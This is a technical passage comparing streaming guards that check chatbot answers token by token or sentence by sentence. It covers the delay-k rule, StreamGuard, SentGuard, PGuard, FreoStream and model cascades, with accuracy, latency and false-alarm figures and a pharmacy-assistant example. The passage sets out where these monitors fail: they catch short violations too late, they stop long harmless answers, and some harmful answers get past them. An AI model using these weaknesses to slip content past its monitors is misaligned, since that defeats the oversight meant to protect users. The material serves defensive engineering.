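One workaround is to run an ordinary checker again after every token. For a 500-token answer, the checker would have to process 125,250 tokens in total. It would also make more mistakes, because it learned to judge complete answers. Li and colleagues measured this on FineHarm:

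| Checker | Reads | Macro F1 | Acceptable answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, an encoder | Complete answers | 96.4% | 3.1% |
| ModernBERT | Partial answers | 93.2% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Complete answers | 92.8% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Partial answers | 78.6% | 36.8% |
| Streaming content monitor, 7B | Partial answers | 97.5% | 2.3% |

The streaming content monitor is their alternative. It is a version of Qwen2.5 with a token scorer in place of the usual output layer. After each new token, the monitor computes a vector from the user's question and the answer so far, and the scorer turns this vector into the probability that the answer is harmful:

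cᵢ = P(harmful | question, t₁, …, tᵢ)

During training, another scorer judges the whole answer from the vector of its last token. Li and colleagues remove this scorer afterwards. Its purpose is to teach the monitor how answers that begin in a certain way tend to end. The training loss has three parts:

L = α L_token + (1 − α) L_whole + β L_logic

L_token and L_whole are binary cross-entropy losses on FineHarm's labels for words and answers. L_logic penalises a particular contradiction between the two scorers. If the whole answer is harmful, at least one of its tokens should be harmful too:

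L_logic = −log(1 − c_whole + c_whole × c_max)

The score for the whole answer is c_whole, and the highest token score is c_max. If c_whole is 0.9 but c_max is only 0.2, the loss is 1.27. If c_max rises to 0.95, the loss falls to 0.05.

The formula barely penalizes the opposite contradiction. If c_whole is 0.1 and c_max is 0.9, the loss is only 0.01, so the monitor has to learn from the token labels not to flag harmless answers. Consistent with this, when Li and colleagues removed L_logic, the 7B monitor's recall on harmful answers fell from 97.2% to 92.4%, but its false-alarm rate also fell, from 2.3% to 0.7%.

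### Waiting for k harmful tokens

A single high-scoring token is weak evidence, so the monitor counts them. Under the delay-k rule, it stops the answer at the first token i for which:

(number of tokens among t₁, …, tᵢ with a score of at least θ) ≥ k

The tokens don't have to be adjacent. Raising k increases precision but lowers recall. At a k of 10, precision is about 0.98 and recall about 0.91. Li and colleagues used a k of 4 for their main results, with θ at 0.6 or 0.7. They suggest a smaller k for services aimed at children and a larger one for customer service, where needless interruptions annoy users.

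The precision of 0.98 comes from a dataset where 44% of the answers are harmful. If only 1 answer in 1,000 were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.06.

When the monitor stopped a harmful answer, it had processed an average of 18% of the answer's tokens. It caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. In a 416-word answer, 18% is about 75 words, which the user may already have read.

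The delay-k rule acts too late to prevent a short violation. A monitor trained on FineHarm's word labels might count "Stop", "taking", "heart" and "tablets" in the pharmacy's reply. With k at 4, it would stop the answer just after the customer had read "Stop taking your heart tablets". The rule is more useful against long instructions, because most of the harm is still to come when the monitor stops the answer.

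The count also never resets, so the monitor is more likely to stop a long harmless answer than a short one. If it wrongly counted 0.5% of harmless tokens, independently of each other, then with k at 4 it would stop about 14% of harmless 400-token answers and about 85% of harmless 1,200-token answers. Counting only recent tokens would reduce this problem, but could miss harm spread thinly through an answer.

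The monitor is much less accurate on data other than FineHarm. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had an F1 of 97.3% on FineHarm but an average F1 of 78.2% over eight sets of responses, including FineHarm. It also flagged 9.1% of answers from WildChat, a collection of real conversations that the paper used as harmless traffic.

### Later designs

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, also scores every token. Its training data labels tokens as safe until the answer first becomes unsafe, and as unsafe or controversial after that. The model flags an answer only after two unsafe predictions in a row.

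Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, argue that such exact labels are expensive to produce and depend on how a particular model splits text into tokens. Their model, StreamGuard, instead forecasts whether the rest of the answer will be harmful. To create its training targets, they had four language models write four continuations each for a partial answer. A guard model scored the 16 completed answers from 0 to 1, and the average became the target:

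v = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₆) / 16

If 12 of 16 continuations of "To build a bomb, first you must" scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the target would be 0.75, even though the text so far gives no instructions.

Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard on 813 unsafe answers. The 8B version flagged 92.6% by the end of the first harmful sentence, flagged 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. The figures for Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B were 89.9%, 2.2% and 7.9%. But in 91% of these answers, the first sentence was already harmful, so the test shows little about answers that turn harmful later.

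Forecasting can also stop an answer over unsafe content that it would never have contained. When Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard on the highest of the 16 scores instead of the average, it flagged 95.1% of the unsafe answers on time, but its false-alarm rate on harmless answers to alarming questions rose from 4.5% to 6.8%.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard, built from a language model with 4 billion parameters, that judges whole sentences. A buffer holds back each sentence until the guard has checked the answer up to that point, while the chatbot writes the next one. Users therefore never see a flagged sentence, whereas a token-level guard without a buffer can only cut off the text after the flagged token.

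The buffer adds little to the total time. A check takes 36 ms on average, while a chatbot that writes 160 tokens per second needs 62.5 ms for a ten-token sentence. Each check therefore finishes before the next sentence is ready, and only the last one delays the end of the answer. Pausing the chatbot for all 16 checks in an average answer would add 576 ms. But the user has to wait for the first sentence to be written and checked, so at 40 tokens per second, the first words would appear after about 286 ms instead of 25 ms.

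An extraction model could use the same buffer to mask personal data before anyone sees it. GLiNER Guard's joint encoder takes 20 ms per request, so in principle it could be fast enough to do this.

PGuard instead uses a small module that reads the chatbot's own internal vectors, so it doesn't need to run a separate language model. The module slows the output of a 122-billion-parameter model by at most 2.3%. It is trained on answers with labeled segments and learns from positions near the end of each segment, where the meaning is clearer. It can score every tenth token instead of every token, so at most nine tokens pass between checks.

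Lin and colleagues report that, of the unsafe answers PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of their tokens. This figure leaves out the unsafe answers PGuard missed, and the researchers obtained it by scoring every token. PGuard also needs access to the chatbot's internals and separate training for each underlying model, so a pharmacy that rents its chatbot from another company probably couldn't use it.

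All three papers include Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B in their tests, so it can serve as a common reference point:

| System | Test | Result | Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming content monitor, 7B | Average F1 on eight response sets | 78.2% | 83.0% |
| PGuard, on Qwen3-8B | Average F1 on the same sets | 85.8% | 83.0% |
| PGuard, on Qwen3-8B | WildChat answers flagged | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| StreamGuard, 8B | Unsafe answers flagged on time | 92.6% | 89.9% |
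| SentGuard, 4B | Unsafe answers flagged within two sentences | 90.7% | 77.8% |
| SentGuard, 4B | Safe answers flagged | 8.1% | 8.5% |

The SentGuard rows are averages over four public test sets. The paper's own averages, 90.5% and 7.41%, also include StreamSafe, a test set that Yu and colleagues built alongside SentGuard's training data.

PGuard has a higher F1 than Qwen3Guard-Stream on the safety benchmarks but interrupts more than twice as many ordinary answers. For a service where nearly all answers are harmless, the extra interruptions could outweigh the higher F1.

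### Whole sentences or single tokens

Yu and colleagues object to token-level guards because a fragment of a sentence often has no clear meaning. For example, the phrase "how to overdose" looks dangerous until the sentence continues with how to prevent it. They argue that guards that classify fragments change their verdicts too often, raise many false alarms and have to run far more often than necessary.

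Developers of token-level guards can reply that a token's score already depends on the question and everything written so far. The guard also doesn't have to act on a single score, and both delay-k and Qwen3Guard-Stream's rule require more evidence before acting. Running a guard at every token can also be fast. Kavumba and colleagues measured between 2.4 and 9.5 ms per decision for the guards they timed, though ten decisions at 9.5 ms each would take longer than one of SentGuard's checks.

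Yu and colleagues' own results only partly support the claim about false alarms. Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged fewer safe answers than SentGuard on XSTest (3.8% against 4.6%) and on WildGuard's test set (4.0% against 4.5%). SentGuard flagged fewer on BeaverTails (7.9% against 10.8%).

SentGuard's clearest advantage is early detection, but this may come more from its training than from its use of sentences. On WildGuard's test set, it caught 88.7% of unsafe answers within two sentences. The same model caught 61.3% when trained only on complete answers. The fairest comparison would be to train one model on sentences and on tokens, using the same data, but Yu and colleagues didn't do this. The buffer is a separate advantage, and a token-level guard could use one too.

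### Asking for a second opinion

A provider can also let a small model handle the easy cases and send the rest to a larger one. In Minko and colleagues' setup, GLiNER Guard's joint encoder passed a PolyGuard response to the larger YuFeng-XGuard whenever the encoder's confidence fell below a threshold.

At 0.020 seconds per request for the encoder and 0.051 for YuFeng-XGuard, 1,000 answers would take:

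| Setup | Sent to YuFeng-XGuard | F1 | Time for 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 0 | 49.1% | 20 s |
| Cascade, threshold 0.95 | 350 | 65.0% | 20 + 350 × 0.051 = 38 s |
| Cascade, threshold 0.99 | 580 | 70.2% | 20 + 580 × 0.051 = 50 s |
| YuFeng-XGuard alone | 1,000 | 79.2% | 51 s |

The cascade with the higher threshold saves just over one second per 1,000 answers, too little to justify the 9-point drop in F1. At these speeds, a cascade saves time only if the encoder sends on fewer than about 61% of the answers.

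If the larger model were as slow as WildGuard, which took 0.744 seconds per answer in the same tests, sending on 580 answers would take 452 seconds, compared with 744 seconds for checking all 1,000. The encoder is also faster under heavy load, taking only about five seconds for 1,000 requests, but Minko and colleagues don't report a heavy-load figure for YuFeng-XGuard.

At the 0.99 threshold, YuFeng-XGuard decided every case in which the encoder was less than 99% confident, so the remaining 9-point gap must come from answers on which the encoder was almost certain and often wrong. Better-calibrated confidence scores would probably help this cascade more than a different threshold would.

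Lin and colleagues used less computation by sending only the answers that PGuard flagged to the larger model, YuFeng-XGuard. PGuard flagged 0.215% of a set of harmless answers, so at that rate the larger model would have to check only about two in every 1,000. Its review reduced the share of blocked answers to 0.056%.

This rule can correct false alarms but can't recover a violation that PGuard missed. On answers to adversarial prompts, the review raised precision from 95% to 100% and left recall at 86.4%. Those percentages could come from a test with as few as 22 harmful answers, so they are rough estimates.

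A second check can also run while the chatbot keeps writing. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds one to the smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. When the token-level guard flags something, a second version of the model predicts how the answer will continue, reasons about the result and gives its own verdict. The system stops the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

On four sets of harmless but sensitive questions answered by GPT-4o, the original guard wrongly blocked an average of 28.4% of answers, and FreoStream blocked 7.2%. Without the second check, FreoStream's rate was 28.7%, so nearly all of the improvement came from that check. Attempts to get harmful answers past the guard succeeded slightly more often with the second check (12.5%) than without it (12.0%). Users can also read more of a harmful answer while the second check is running, unless the provider holds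 the text back.

People are much slower than any of these models. If a reviewer needed 30 seconds per answer, checking 580 of every 1,000 answers would take nearly five hours, while checking two would take a minute. Customers won't wait that long in either case, so human review is mostly useful after the conversation, for correcting thresholds and following up serious cases.

### Matching the action to the cost of a mistake

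A flag can lead to different actions in different categories. Even for the same kind of violation, a gentle action justifies a lower threshold than a drastic one. This is because the earlier threshold, 1 / (1 + λ), depends on both the harm and the action, where λ is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. If one miss is as bad as 100 wrongly masked names, the provider should mask a name whenever the flag has more than about a 1% chance of being correct. If one miss is only as bad as two wrongly stopped answers, the provider should stop an answer only when that chance is above 33%.

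Masking a name by mistake usually does little harm. A customer who reads "[person] will have your prescription ready at four" still knows when to come. But GLiNER Guard can extract products as well as people, and a pharmacy that masked products might hide the name of a medicine, so it should leave products out of its masking rules.

Stopping a medical answer by mistake can be dangerous. Wang and colleagues warn that a token-level guard may block an answer at the word "overdose" even when the answer is about preventing one. A partial answer can also be worse than none. If a guard stopped "Take two tablets every four hours, but no more than eight a day" at the comma, the reader would see the dose without the daily limit. For medical answers, the pharmacy should hold back each sentence until the check is complete. If it blocks anything, it should show a message with a way to reach a pharmacist.

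For the pharmacy's assistant, sensible settings might be:

| Flag | Action | Cost if the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's phone number | Mask it at a low threshold | The customer has to ask for the number |
| Insult | Remove the sentence | Usually very little |
| Medical advice | Hold the sentence and ask a larger model | A short delay, or missing advice if both models are wrong |
| Instructions for a weapon | Withhold the whole answer | The customer loses a harmless answer |

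With these settings, the system would immediately remove the phone number and "He is an idiot" from the original reply. It would hide the sentence about the heart tablets, which scored only 0.62, until the larger model had checked it.
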